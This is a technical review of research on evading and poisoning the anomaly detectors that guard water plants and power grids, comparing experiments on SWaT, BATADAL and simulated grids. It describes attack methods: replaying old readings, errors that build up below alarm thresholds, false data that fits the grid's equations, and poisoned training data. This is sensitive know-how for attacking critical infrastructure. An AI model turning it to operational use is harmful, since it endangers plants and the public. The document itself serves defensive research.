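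- *Temporal consistency* means that each reading follows plausibly from the one before, including at the moments when the false data begins and ends.
- *Statistical properties* include a sensor's usual average, spread and measurement noise.

A detector can't detect violations of a property it doesn't check. Of the nine published detectors the paper classifies, two check each sensor separately and so don't check spatial consistency at all, including the one Urbina and colleagues used. Only two of the nine fully check the statistical properties. The paper attributes the resilient detector's success to the properties it checks.

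But some false signals also got past detectors designed to check the properties those signals violated. A model may receive data from every sensor and still learn only loosely how the sensors constrain each other. One plausible reason is that normal recordings contain no physically impossible combinations of readings, so a model can score well on them without learning which combinations are impossible.

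An attack that uses a constant value is in one respect more worrying than the white-box attacks, because it requires almost no knowledge, whereas Zizzo and colleagues' attacker needed the detector's internals and a good model of the plant. However, a few simple checks alongside the detector might catch a constant value, while they would do little against readings that an attacker has computed to look normal.

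### Two recent papers that need careful reading

In the introduction to *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems*, Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2025) say that altered samples significantly reduce the detection rate on SWaT. In their experiments, they altered records from the SWaT attack recording, added 112,480 of them to the normal training data, and trained three classifiers on the mixture. They then tested the classifiers on the unaltered attack recording, so the experiments do not test the claim in the introduction.

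The best classifier caught 34,060 of the 53,900 attack records, or about 63%, with no false alarms. The paper reports this as 95% accuracy. The random forest labelled every record as normal and caught no attacks, but its accuracy was still 88% because 88% of the records were normal. The paper lists its recall as 1.0 because it counts normal records as the class to be found. The training samples came from the same 36 attacks as the test samples, so the 63% is a poor guide to how well the best classifier would detect unfamiliar attacks. These results provide no evidence about whether attackers can evade the classifiers.

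The 2026 benchmark by Ghosh and colleagues tests evasion more broadly than the earlier work, covering fourteen detectors, ten on SWaT and four on BATADAL. The attacker has oracle access but doesn't know the type of model or how it prepares its data. They can make small changes to sensor readings, within each sensor's valid range, but can't change the states of pumps and valves.

Recall fell to zero, or within 0.0001 of it, for ten of the fourteen detectors. Ghosh and colleagues had trained one of these ten on altered samples as a defence, but its recall still fell to zero. Two detectors on BATADAL kept a recall of 0.37. Recall rose for the remaining two.

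The precision and accuracy results complicate these findings. The table covers six of the detectors on SWaT. The false alarm rates are calculated from the published recall and accuracy, given that attacks make up 12.14% of the test data.

| Detector | Recall before | Recall after | False alarm rate before | False alarm rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.98 | 0 | 1% | 100% |
| Convolutional neural network | 0.99 | 0 | 0.2% | 100% |
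| Naive Bayes (weighs each signal separately) | 0.85 | 0 | 16% | 43% |
| One-class support vector machine (learns from normal data) | 0.69 | 0 | 0.3% | 86% |
| Feedforward neural network | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.5% | 37% |
| Support vector machine | 0.85 | 1.00 | 3% | 100% |

After the attack, the support vector machine had a recall of 1 and a precision and accuracy of 0.1214 each. A detector that raises an alarm at every moment gets exactly these scores. It catches every attack, but only 12.14% of its alarms are real, and its accuracy is the same because every decision it makes is an alarm. Ghosh and colleagues count the support vector machine as one of two detectors that kept some robustness. It did resist concealment, but no operator could use a detector with so many false alarms.

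The other detector, the feedforward network, held up. They suggest this is because it smooths the data first, which may dampen small changes. Its precision still fell from 0.96 to 0.27, and it raised a false alarm at more than a third of normal moments.

The random forest's result is odder. Its accuracy after the attack was zero, meaning it raised an alarm whenever the plant was normal and missed every attack, so an operator could get the right answer by inverting its output. This happens because the benchmark alters attack records to hide them and also alters normal records to cause false alarms. A real attacker who wanted to stay hidden would alter only the attack records. The recall column is therefore the one that measures evasion, and the collapse in accuracy overstates how much harm a stealthy attacker would do.

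The benchmark also gives some idea of how much oracle access helps an attacker. When the attacker worked from a stand-in model instead of refining each change against the detector itself, the random forest's recall stayed between 0.71 and 0.79 across several attack methods and both tight and loose limits on the size of the changes. The stand-in agreed with the random forest on 98% of records but was still much less useful to the attacker than the real detector. These results don't show whether a real intruder could query a plant's detector in this way.

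Memorisation might also explain the drop from 0.98 to 0. Kus and colleagues found that supervised classifiers tend to memorise the attacks in their training data, so any small change to a known attack might make it unfamiliar to them. The benchmark doesn't include random changes of the same size, which would have shown how much of the loss came from the attacker's skill. But memorisation can't explain the whole drop, because the one-class support vector machine learned from normal data alone and also fell to zero.

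### Does evasion transfer between detectors?

An attacker who can't reach the real detector might prepare false readings on a copy. Zizzo and colleagues trained a second detector with the same design and data as the first, and gave it the readings that had evaded the first. With 12 sensors, 18 of the 23 attacks that evaded the first detector also evaded the second. With 26 signals, 15 of 27 did. The second detector caught the other 12 even though it was the same model retrained, which suggests that some of the false readings depended on quirks of one trained network. Zizzo and colleagues describe this as black-box knowledge, but in this report's terms an attacker who has the training data and the design is a grey-box attacker.

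The black-box readings that Erba and colleagues produced transferred better. They made these readings resemble normal operation without tuning them to any particular detector. On BATADAL, the readings also lowered the recall of a recurrent network and a convolutional network, and recall fell most for the recurrent network. Readings that resemble normal operation in general should be a problem for any detector trained on data from the same plant, whatever its architecture.

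Ghosh and colleagues tested four pairs of detectors and report transfer rates from 0.12 to 0.96 for their own attack. The transfer rate is the share of altered records that the second detector misjudges. About 88% of SWaT records are normal, so most of these errors can be false alarms. For altered records passed from a neural network to the random forest, the rate was 0.90. Attacks make up only 0.12 of the data, so false alarms must account for at least 0.78 of the 0.90. A high transfer rate therefore doesn't show that attacks hidden from the first detector also evaded the second.

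The lowest transfer rate may be just as misleading. Altered records from a decision tree had a transfer rate of 0.1214 on the convolutional network. Ghosh and colleagues treat this as a failure, which they attribute to the tree taking windows of time as input while the network takes single moments. But 0.1214 is also the share of attack records in the test. The simplest way to get that number is for the network to label every record as normal, missing every attack and raising no false alarms. That would be a complete success for an attacker who wants to hide. The paper doesn't give recall for the transferred records, so we can't tell from its results which interpretation is right.

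### When the controller reads the same false data

Kravchik and Shabtai's result on SWaT was much more encouraging for defenders. Their attacker had white-box knowledge and could alter several sensors, initially by any amount. But in their setup the PLC and the detector received the same readings, so the attacker had to deceive both at once.

They worked with eighteen SWaT attacks that rely on false sensor readings. In one, the attacker makes a tank appear fuller than it is, so that the PLC lets it run dry. The attacker succeeded against a detector that modelled only this level sensor. The reported level stayed high, and the detector's forecast followed it closely enough to avoid an alarm.

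Kravchik and Shabtai then added one more signal to the model. The attacker could still find readings that evaded the detector, but those readings no longer kept the reported level high, so the tank would not have run dry. Tests with autoencoders gave the same result. For some other attacks, the attacker had to give up the intended effect to evade even a single-signal detector. When the researchers limited the size of the changes, evasion failed in every experiment.

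Their explanation is that the laws of physics, the continuity of the signals and the PLC's own logic greatly limit the changes an attacker can make. An attacker can change a photograph's pixels almost independently and still have a valid photograph, but a change in a tank's level has to fit the flows in and out.

The evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests. The paper describes the results in words and shows a few examples, but it doesn't give a count for all eighteen attacks. The researchers had no access to the plant and worked entirely from recorded data. In a real plant, the PLC would respond to a false reading by switching a pump or a valve, which would change every later reading. Recorded readings can't change in response, so the tests can't show whether a patient attacker could have steered the plant into a state where the false readings made sense. Kravchik and Shabtai acknowledge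 that other attacks might still succeed and that tests on a real system are needed.

A search for an attack can also fail even when a successful attack exists. Zizzo and colleagues found that forecasting detectors are hard to evade because changing one reading also changes the forecast that later readings have to match. Some search methods worked much better than others despite this difficulty. Part of the resistance that Kravchik and Shabtai saw may therefore be due to their search method.

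### What explains the difference

The studies differ in many ways, but the route of the false data seems to matter most.

| Study | Who receives the false readings | Attacker's knowledge | Must the false readings themselves cause the damage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erba and colleagues | Detector only | White-box or black-box | No |
| Zizzo and colleagues | Detector only | White-box, plus a model of the plant | No |
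| *No Need to Know Physics* | Detector only | No model of the plant | No |
| Ghosh and colleagues | PLC and detector, in principle | Oracle access | Not tested |
| Kravchik and Shabtai | PLC and detector | White-box | Yes |

When the attacker can send separate data to the detector, the false readings only have to look normal, because the damage comes from something else, such as a malicious command to a pump. Physics can't prevent this, because the readings no longer have to match what is happening in the plant. For example, the attacker can replay yesterday's readings, which were physically consistent when the sensors recorded them. The attacker is limited by how many sensors they control, since any other sensor could reveal a contradiction.

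When the PLC receives the same readings as the detector, misleading the PLC conflicts with evading the detector. To make the PLC overfill a tank, the attacker has to report a level that is too low. But if a flow meter the attacker hasn't altered shows water coming in, the detector predicts that the reported level will rise, and the closer the attacker keeps the reported level to that prediction, the closer it gets to the true level.

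The type of detector is a less convincing explanation. One detector that Erba and colleagues fooled on BATADAL was a convolutional network they rebuilt from an earlier paper by Kravchik and Shabtai. A similar design therefore failed when the attacker could deceive the detector alone, but held up when the attacker also had to deceive the PLC. The datasets and attack methods also differed, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it's the closest these studies come to one.

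The benchmark by Ghosh and colleagues is harder to interpret. They put the attacker between the sensors and the PLCs, so the PLCs should receive the altered readings too. But they score only the detector's outputs on recorded data and don't check whether the altered readings would still cause damage. The changes were small, so many of the original attacks would probably still have worked. If so, the result conflicts with Kravchik and Shabtai's finding that small changes were never enough.

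The conflict may be partly due to differences between the detectors. Most of those in the benchmark learned from labelled attacks, while Kravchik and Shabtai's learned only from normal operation. Ghosh and colleagues cite Kravchik and Shabtai as the source of their convolutional network, but its recall before the attack was 0.99, against 0.79 for the original, so the two versions probably work quite differently. These differences don't explain why detectors in the benchmark that learned from normal data also failed. The clearest way to resolve the conflict would be to run the same detector and the same attacks on a working test plant, sending false data only to the detector in one trial and to both the detector and the PLC in another, but none of these studies did this.

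Even if Kravchik and Shabtai are right, physical constraints may slow an attacker down without stopping the attack. In the worked example in the report's first section, the detector checked a reading every ten seconds and allowed errors of up to 3 mm. Because each forecast started from the last reported level, an attacker could add 3 mm of error at every reading without triggering an alarm. The total error would reach 18 mm in a minute and more than a metre in an hour. A detector that compared the reported level with a second, independent gauge would detect the error long before then.

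Blakely (2026), in *Physics-Bounded Robustness Evaluation of Anomaly Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, focuses on changes that can each be acceptable alone but significant in total, so a detector might never receive a reading that looks wrong. Blakely proposes testing detectors with changes that stay within a plant's validated physical limits, instead of the arbitrary changes that standard robustness tests use. Such a test would measure how much protection the plant's physics provides, which the experiments on recorded data have mostly had to assume.

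## Can detectors in power grids be evaded?

Detectors in power grids can be evaded. Grid operators check incoming data against a full set of equations for what every meter should read in any given condition of the grid, which most of the water detectors could not do. But false data that fits the equations passes the check no matter how large an error it causes, and learned detectors that test for the same kind of consistency have the same weakness. Detectors that compare the grid with its own usual behaviour catch some of this false data.

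### How state estimation works

Engineers describe a grid as a network of buses, the points where lines, generators and customers connect. The state of the grid is the magnitude and angle of the voltage at every bus. The angle is the timing of the alternating voltage relative to a reference bus, and differences in angle largely determine how much power flows along each line. Conventional meters measure power flows and voltage magnitudes but not angles, so the control centre has to calculate the angles.

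Sayghe, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks*, describe two forms of this calculation. The full version, known as AC, uses nonlinear equations that a computer has to solve in repeated steps. The simplified version, known as DC, ignores the resistance of the lines and treats all voltage magnitudes as equal. This makes the equations linear:

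z = Hx + e

Here z is the list of measurements, x is the unknown state, and e is the meters' errors. H is a table of numbers that converts a state into the readings it should produce.

There are more measurements than unknowns, and every meter is slightly wrong, so no state fits all the readings exactly. The estimator picks the state x̂ that makes this sum as small as possible:

J = sum over all meters of (reading − expected reading)² ÷ (variance of that meter's error)

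The expected readings are Hx̂, so the differences, called residuals, are z − Hx̂. Dividing by the variance gives accurate meters more weight. The standard bad-data test raises an alarm if J is large even for the best-fitting state.

Suppose one line brings power into a junction and two lines carry it out. The state is the two outgoing flows, and the incoming flow must equal their sum. The three meters read 100, 60 and 46 megawatts, each with a typical error of 1 megawatt.

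| Meter | Reading | Best fit | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming line | 100 | 102 | −2 |
| First outgoing line | 60 | 58 | 2 |
| Second outgoing line | 46 | 44 | 2 |

J is 4 + 4 + 4 = 12. Three readings and two unknowns leave one spare reading, so under ordinary noise alone J would average 1 and exceed 6.6 only about once in a hundred times. At 12, it sets off the alarm. The three residuals are the same size, so the test doesn't show which meter is wrong. Real grids have more overlap than this. The simulated grids that Hoque and colleagues used have about three measurements for each unknown.

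### Books that balance but are false

In *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009) showed that false data can get past this test. If the false readings match what the meters would show in some other state of the grid, according to the grid model, the estimator returns that other state and the residuals stay exactly the same. J therefore doesn't change and no alarm sounds, however wrong the estimated state is.

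An auditor who only checks that a company's accounts balance has the same problem. If somebody alters one entry, the totals no longer agree and the auditor notices. If somebody invents a sale and makes every related entry match, the books still balance, and checking the arithmetic again won't expose the fraud. The auditor would have to count the stock in the warehouse, or ask why a small shop suddenly has the sales of a large one.

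Engineers had refined bad-data tests for decades, and had designed some to catch multiple errors that mask one another. Liu and colleagues found that all of these tests relied on the assumption that bad measurements make the squared residuals large. That assumption is reasonable for broken meters, which don't coordinate their errors.

The proof covers only the linear model, and the attacker has to know the grid's current layout and be able to alter its meters. In a longer version of the paper, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) call these strong requirements and add that experienced operators might notice something odd. Hoque and colleagues reproduced the result in simulation with the full AC equations. Their false data moved the estimated angle at one bus by 4 degrees while J stayed at 43.6. A detector that used J to separate attacked snapshots from normal ones did no better than chance.

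Other cyber-physical systems share this weakness. *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2012) calls an attack undetectable if some normal operating condition would produce the same output. A static monitor, which judges each snapshot separately, can miss attacks that a dynamic monitor would detect, because a dynamic monitor also uses the equations for how the system changes over time. In this theory, sending test signals into the system doesn't help a dynamic monitor detect more attacks.

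A related paper, *Cyber-Physical Attacks in Power Networks* (2011), proves that static detectors miss every attack that targets the grid itself rather than its readings, because the readings still agree with one another. It also helps explain why the test in the junction example couldn't find the faulty meter. Identifying which readings are false is harder than detecting that some are. A static detector can fail to identify an attack on a given number of readings if an attack on up to twice that number could go undetected.

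These results treat detection as all or nothing. *Information-Theoretic Attacks in the Smart Grid* (2017) uses a general result from statistics that covers the cases in between. Let D be the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how different the data look with and without the attack. For a fixed false-alarm rate and a long run of n independent samples, the best possible detector misses the attack with a probability of roughly

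e^(−nD)

If D is 0.01, the formula gives about 37% after 100 samples and less than 0.01% after 1,000, so even a small difference can be detected if it persists. If D is zero, no amount of data or training helps, and a detector that flags 5% of normal data will also flag 5% of attack data.

### Learned detectors that check consistency

Researchers turned to machine learning largely because the residual test had failed, and several other statistical tests also had gaps. According to Sayghe and colleagues, some of these tests missed attacks that replaced current readings with old ones from the same distribution.

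*Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection* (Xiao and Weng, 2026) argues that many learned detectors have the original problem too. The paper treats each set of measurements as a point in a space with one dimension per meter. The points that obey the grid's equations form a curved surface, which the paper calls the measurement manifold. J is the squared distance from the reported point to this surface, after scaling for the noise in each meter.

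An autoencoder trained on normal data learns an approximation of the surface, and its reconstruction error is roughly the distance to that approximation. Both detectors can catch points off the surface, but neither has a basis for flagging a false point on it. Xiao and Weng conclude that this limit comes from the geometry of the measurements, and that a better design for this kind of detector won't remove it.

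Xiao and Weng tested the argument on six simulated grids with 14 to 200 buses, using real demand data from a utility in Pittsburgh. They set both the standard test and a learned detector based on reconstruction error to flag 5% of normal data. In one series of tests, 95.1% of the false data passed the standard test and 96.9% passed the learned one. When they tripled the size of the false changes, the figures were 92.4% and 94.6%. The learned detector caught slightly less of the false data, which they attribute to its not using the grid's equations.

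The false data generally passed both tests a little more often than normal data would. This suggests it was cleaner than real measurements, which always contain some noise. A detector that also flagged unusually small residuals might have caught some of it, at least until the attacker adapted. Few of the water detectors in *No Need to Know Physics* made this kind of check either.

The experiments included only one learned detector, and the attacker had recordings of past measurements. The argument also doesn't apply to detectors that look for changes over time. But other learned detectors have done badly too. *Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN* (Islam, Kurban and colleagues, 2026) reports that ten of them missed an average of 84% of one kind of false data on a simulated 300-bus grid. The attacker had neither the grid model nor any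 details of the detectors.

A learned detector can still make an attacker's task harder if the residual test runs alongside it. *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (Zografopoulos, Largman and colleagues, 2026), an IEEE task force report, compares attacks on image classifiers with attacks on grid detectors. Small changes that reliably fool an image classifier rarely fooled the grid detector. As the changes grew, they set off the residual test before they fooled the learned detector.

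Later attacks evaded both tests, but the more reliably they did so, the more they weakened the original attack. This resembles Kravchik and Shabtai's result for water systems, although the grid attacker usually seems to lose some of the attack's effect rather than all of it.

### One detector under harder tests

Hoque and colleagues ran increasingly difficult tests on one type of detector, a random forest that takes both network traffic and physical measurements as input. Their first dataset consists of recordings from a test system, cut into 1,529 half-second windows. The forest classifies each window as normal or as one of five kinds of attack, such as ransomware or false data injection. The scores are F1 averaged over the six classes.

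| Test | F1 |
|---|---|
| Shuffled data | 0.96 |
| Later data, average of eight splits | 0.88 |
| Later data, last quarter of each recording | 0.80 |
| Attack: changes found by random search | 0.79 |
| Attack: changes prepared on a stand-in model | 0.80 |
| Attack: changes fitted to the detector itself | 0.67 |
| Attack: the same, with traffic data altered too | 0.34 |

The paper tests its attacks on shuffled data, where the score before an attack is 0.96, rather than on later data, where it is 0.88. The combined effect of an attack and the passage of time could therefore be worse than either alone. The two weaker attacks lowered F1 no more than the passage of time did, since testing on the last quarter of each recording also brought it down to 0.80.

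Hoque and colleagues say that the attacks that produced the scores of 0.67 and 0.34 aren't feasible on a real grid. The dataset contains no map of the grid, so the altered measurements don't have to obey the grid's physics. The attacker also edits the detector's inputs directly, including averages and packet counts that a real intruder could influence only indirectly. The researchers treat the scores as a bound on how much damage such changes could do.

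The scores also don't measure how many attacks went unnoticed. If the forest misclassifies ransomware as a backdoor, its F1 falls, but the operator still gets an alarm. Each kind of attack was also recorded in a separate session, so the forest may partly have learned to tell the sessions apart. Time-ordered testing doesn't prevent this, so even the scores without evasion are upper limits.

In a second experiment, the false data had to satisfy the grid's equations. On a simulated 14-bus grid with the linear model, a random forest learned to separate normal measurements from false data that left the residuals unchanged, with an F1 of 0.97. When the attacker adjusted the false data to evade the forest under the same constraint, F1 fell to 0.33. The forest had probably stopped detecting attacks altogether, because the experiment used equal numbers of normal and attacked records, and a detector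 that labels them all normal would also score 0.33.

But hiding an attack is easy if the attacker can shrink it until it does nothing, and the paper doesn't say that the attack in this test still had to cause a harmful error. It does say so for a variant with some lines unmetered, where the forest caught 26% of the false data. That figure is more informative because it shows that physical constraints alone didn't protect the detector, even when the attack had to keep some of its effect.

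### What network traffic reveals

The traffic experiment used recorded messages in a protocol that control centres use to communicate with substations. The detector read only the message headers, which show which devices are communicating, how often, and with what type of message. It didn't read the values inside the messages. Hoque and colleagues cut the recordings into 7,107 two-minute windows, of which 637 contained attacks.

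| Attack | Share of attack windows caught |
|---|---|
| Blocking reports | 0.98 |
| Replaying old messages | 0.87 |
| Intercepting messages and altering them | 0.35 |
| Impersonating a device | 0.32 |
| Changing reported values | 0.11 |

The first two attacks are structural, meaning they change the pattern of the traffic, while the other three mainly change the content of the messages. Replaying every sensor's readings hid almost everything in the water experiments, but here replay left clear traces in the traffic, presumably because the attacker had to send extra messages. An attacker who had taken over the controller that normally sends the readings might not leave these traces.

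The detector raised false alarms on 2.4% of normal windows, or about six in an eight-hour shift, which Hoque and colleagues think is too many for a control room. A detector that flagged windows at random at the same rate would catch about 2.4% of the attacks, and even the lowest score, 0.11, is above that. Some value-changing attacks therefore disturbed the traffic, and the messages in the interception attack were measurably more unusual than normal ones. Header data provides some evidence of false values, though it is weak.

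The forest also had low confidence on many of the attacks it missed. For attacks that changed the messages' content, its confidence was below 0.7 in 91–96% of the windows it wrongly labeled normal. Having a person review the low-confidence windows might catch some of these attacks. However, excluding those windows from the score raised F1 only from 0.75 to 0.79.

To find out which data reveals which attack, Hoque and colleagues went back to the simulated 14-bus grid and gave a detector the traffic data, the residuals, or both. They aimed for false alarms on 5% of normal records and got about 6%. The table gives the share of each attack that the detector caught.

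| What the detector reads | Structural attack on the network | False values that break the grid's equations | False values that obey them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Residuals | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.07 |
| Both | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.06 |

Chance alone would give a score of 0.06. The clean division is largely a result of how the experiment was designed. The network traffic in this test is simulated, and the structural attack changes only the traffic data, leaving the measurements consistent, while the other two attacks change only the measurements. Hoque and colleagues describe this part of the table as a consistency check, not independent confirmation.

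The middle column shows that an attacker who knows only part of the grid can be easier to catch than one who makes a single crude change, because the first makes large changes that are inconsistent with each other. Partial replay backfired in the BATADAL tests for a similar reason.

### Usual states and changes over time

Even if the books balanced, the auditor could ask whether the sales were plausible for that shop. Hoque and colleagues built two tests for the grid that work similarly. Both use the full AC equations and the sequence of estimated states rather than the residuals.

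The first test forecasts the next value of an estimated angle from its recent trend and keeps a cumulative sum of the errors, like the CUSUM rule for the water tank. A sudden false jump stands out immediately, but if the false change grows slowly, the forecast follows it and the errors stay small.

The second test checks whether each new estimate fits the grid's usual states. Demand at different buses tends to move together, and the physics of the grid ties the voltages to one another, so the grid's usual states are only a small part of what is physically possible. On the 14-bus grid, a state consists of 27 numbers, but six directions of variation were enough to describe normal operation. The test uses PCA to learn these directions from normal data, then measures how far each new estimate lies from them. This distance depends on the size of the error, not on how quickly it built up.

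For each speed, the table gives the share of 50 attacks that each test caught. Hoque and colleagues aimed to set both tests to the same 5% false-alarm rate.

| How fast the false change grows | 14-bus: change over time | 14-bus: usual states | 118-bus: change over time | 118-bus: usual states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Slow | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Slowest tested | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.48 |

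At the slowest speed on the larger grid, the test of change over time caught 14% of the attacks. The test of usual states caught 48% and also raised fewer false alarms, on 1.1% of normal sequences compared with 6.7%. The 48% is based on only 50 attacks, so the true rate could be as low as 34%. A theoretical calculation had predicted that the test of usual states would catch almost all of the attacks. The two tests combined caught 40%, slightly less than the test of usual states alone.

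The slowest attacks were also the smallest, because each sequence on the larger grid had only 40 steps and a slow attack had little time to build up. On the 14-bus grid, the test of usual states could detect an error of about 0.36 degrees, and the slowest attack reached about 0.46 degrees before the sequence ended. Hoque and colleagues suspect that the attacks on the larger grid stayed too small to detect, but they haven't measured the smallest detectable error there. If they're right, the test would catch these attacks once the error grew, and 48% understates its practical value. Urbina and colleagues' measure, the largest error an attacker can cause without raising an alarm, would be more useful here.

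Two features of the experiment favour the test of usual states. The attacker falsified one angle at a time, and on average 88% of such a change falls outside the usual directions. A change spread carefully over many buses could stay much closer to those directions, and Hoque and colleagues haven't tested the detector against such an attack. The normal data also came from simulated demand. On a real grid, lines go out for maintenance, new solar farms open and heat waves arrive, so the range of usual states should be wider and shift over time.

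There is little public evidence from real grids about learned models of any kind. Sadric, Pütz and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Machine Learning*, surveyed nearly 800 papers on models that use a grid's network structure for tasks ranging from forecasting to security. They found that real-world deployment is limited and that many results are hard to reproduce because there are so few open datasets and standard benchmarks.

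### Does the data matter more than the model?

Hoque and colleagues conclude that the data a detector observes, not its model, determines what it can detect. In its narrowest form, this claim is certainly true, because no detector can find evidence of an attack in data that contains none.

An operator with a detector like this one would probably gain more from a second source of data than from a more sophisticated model. On the paired recordings, a forest that read only physical measurements had an F1 of 0.77, and one that also read network traffic reached 0.96. But when Hoque and colleagues tested five types of model on later data, the four nonlinear ones differed by only 0.03.

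The experiments on consistent false data suggest the opposite. The test of change over time and the test of usual states used the same sequence of estimated states, but at the slowest speed on the 14-bus grid, the first caught 10% of the attacks and the second caught all of them. The second test's performance also depended on how many directions of variation it used. It worked well with 4 to 20, less well with three or fewer, and not at all with all 27, because every possible state then counts as usual.

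The random forest on the same grid is another counterexample. Before the attacker tried to evade it, it scored 0.97 on false data that obeyed the grid's equations, while a detector that read the residuals did no better than chance. The residuals come from the same measurements that the forest read, but calculating them means subtracting the best-fitting state, which is the part the attacker changed, so the calculation removed the trace of the attack.

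Hoque and colleagues' claim would mean very little if the residuals, the trend and the distance from usual states counted as different observables even when they all come from the same meters, because turning data into such quantities is most of what a model does. It's more accurate to say that the recorded data limits what any detector can catch, and that the choice of detector determines how much of that it catches. These are also separate decisions for an operator, since adding a trace to the data may require new meters or access to another network, while making better use of an existing trace may require only new software.

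The same distinction narrows Xiao and Weng's conclusion. The test of usual states uses PCA, so it is also a kind of reconstruction detector. It caught false data that obeyed the grid's equations because it had learned the states the grid normally visits, a much smaller set than the states physics allows. Their limit therefore applies to learned detectors that treat roughly any physically possible state as normal. A detector that accepts fewer states as normal can do better, but it will raise more false alarms whenever the grid does something legitimate for the first time.

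Even a detector like that would miss false data that shows the grid in an ordinary state for the time of day, reached at an ordinary pace. To catch such data, a grid operator would need a measurement that the attacker can't alter. Similarly, an auditor couldn't find an invented sale of a normal size on a normal day by analyzing the books, and would have to visit the warehouse.

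## Can an attacker corrupt what a detector learns?

An attacker who gets false data into a detector's training records can often make it accept a later attack as normal. Doing this through a running plant takes patience and detailed knowledge, but some detectors fail when just 1% of their stored training records come from attacks.

### Why plants retrain their detectors

Plants retrain their detectors because normal behaviour drifts, and without retraining a detector can lose all its accuracy. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2021) cites a test plant that researchers recorded at two times. A detector trained on the older recording was useless on the newer one until the researchers retrained it.

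Retraining assumes that the new data is normal. Suppose a detector accepts any tank level within 20 cm of its forecast, and a faulty gauge starts reading 10 cm too high. The readings raise no alarm, so they go into the next training set. If the model learns only from recent readings, its forecasts move up by about 10 cm. A reading 25 cm too high would once have raised an alarm, but it is now only 15 cm from the forecast and passes. If recent readings make up a tenth of the training set, the forecasts move by only about 1 cm, but the detector also adapts slowly to real changes in the plant.

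False data can reach the training set in two ways. Some detectors update during operation, so false readings have to get past the current version of the detector before the next version can learn from them. The PLC may also act on those readings. Other detectors learn from stored records, which someone with access to the historian could alter without affecting the plant or having to get past a detector. CISA warns that gathering a plant's data in one place can help attackers plan more targeted damage.

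Stored records can also be corrupted by accident. Ozbek and colleagues list missing labels, misaligned event times and carelessly merged files among the causes. If a working plant's attack times were wrong, as some are in SWaT, its "normal" data would include records of attacks.

*Blind Concealment from Reconstruction-based Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (2023) points out that vendors train commercial detectors on the customer's process data, which gives an attacker another place to tamper with that data. The paper tests backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a detector report "normal" whatever the sensors read. The attacker could add training data but knew nothing about the physical process. Four of the five backdoors worked against autoencoders on BATADAL data, and the most effective lowered the detector's average accuracy to 0.19.

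Power grids have the same problem. The survey *Data Poisoning* (2024) describes studies in which poisoned data weakened smart-meter anomaly detectors, electricity-theft detectors and the bad-data tests used in state estimation.

### Poisoning a detector that updates during operation

The main experiments appear in three papers by Kravchik, Shabtai and their collaborators, with increasingly worrying results. The attacker controls a sensor and knows everything about the detector, including when it retrains. The PLC and the detector receive the same false readings. In this setup, attackers trying to evade a detector that had already been trained usually had to give up the damage they wanted to cause. Poisoning might avoid that problem by first changing what the detector expects.

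The detector is an autoencoder that retrains on recent data, leaving out anything that raised an alarm. Poisoning succeeds only if neither the false training data nor the later attack raises an alarm, and the retrained detector still raises no false alarms on normal data.

| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks tested | 10 recorded SWaT attacks | 7 of the same attacks, re-created in SWaT's normal data | The 2021 tests, plus BATADAL, WADI and a simulated chemical plant |
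| Outcome | None succeeded at full size | All 7 succeeded against the least resistant detector | All 4 attacks on the simulated plant succeeded |

*Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020) found that the autoencoder resisted poisoning for all ten SWaT attacks that suited the test. When the attacks were made smaller, four went undetected. One of the four was small enough to stay below the alarm threshold without any poisoning, and halving the threshold exposed it. Adding two related signals to the model stopped the other three. Kravchik and Shabtai concluded that physical data is hard to poison because its signals constrain each other. They also suggested that their network had too few parameters to learn the attack without changing its predictions for normal data.

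The 2021 paper reached nearly the opposite conclusion. When the detector looked at very short time windows, poisoning worked for all seven attacks. With longer windows, it still worked for six. One of these attacks makes a tank appear fuller than it is, so the PLC drains it. In 2020, poisoning had failed against a model of four signals, even after the researchers cut the attack to less than half its size. In 2021, it succeeded against a model of the same four signals with the same threshold, and needed only one or two false sequences.

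The 2021 paper doesn't cite the 2020 one, so we have to infer the reasons for the reversal. The 2021 attacks were probably easier to hide. Kravchik and colleagues didn't know the true sensor readings during the recorded attacks, so they re-created the attacks in normal data, which the model already fitted well. They also left out the three most extreme attacks, two of which had moved a flow reading more than twenty times its normal range. None of the re-created attacks moved a reading by more than its full normal range. The search for poison may also have improved. On artificial signals, the 2020 search failed for large attacks, while the 2021 search could hide almost any attack given unlimited time.

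The 2020 result is therefore weak evidence that autoencoders resist poisoning, because it shows only that one search failed on one set of attacks. The 2021 attack succeeded, but it was tested on recorded data, which can't change in response to a false reading, and the attacker had full knowledge of the detector.

### What made poisoning harder

Kravchik and colleagues tested three ways to make poisoning harder:

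- *A lower alarm threshold.* The detector learns only from data that raised no alarm, so a lower threshold limits how far each round of false data can depart from the forecast. On SWaT, the researchers could lower the threshold from 0.2 to 0.05 without causing false alarms.
- *A longer window of time.* Each reading belongs to several overlapping windows, so a false reading has to fit with more of the readings around it. For one attack, lengthening the window from 2 readings to 30 raised the number of false sequences needed from 1 to 15. The cost was small. The detector's F1 on ordinary SWaT attacks was 0.846 with single readings and 0.828 with windows of 30.
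- *Two detectors with different windows.* An alarm from either one counts, so the same false data has to poison both.

They tested the third idea only on artificial signals, with original training data as long as ten false sequences. The table shows how many false sequences were needed.

| Detector | Smaller attack | Larger attack |
|---|---|---|
| Short window | 5 | 8 |
| Long window | 3 | 5 |
| Both | 12 | 62 |

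The pair didn't prevent poisoning, but the larger attack required about six times as much false data as there was original training data. In a real plant, that would give operators more time to notice something wrong, and ordinary drift might undo some of the poisoning before it was complete.

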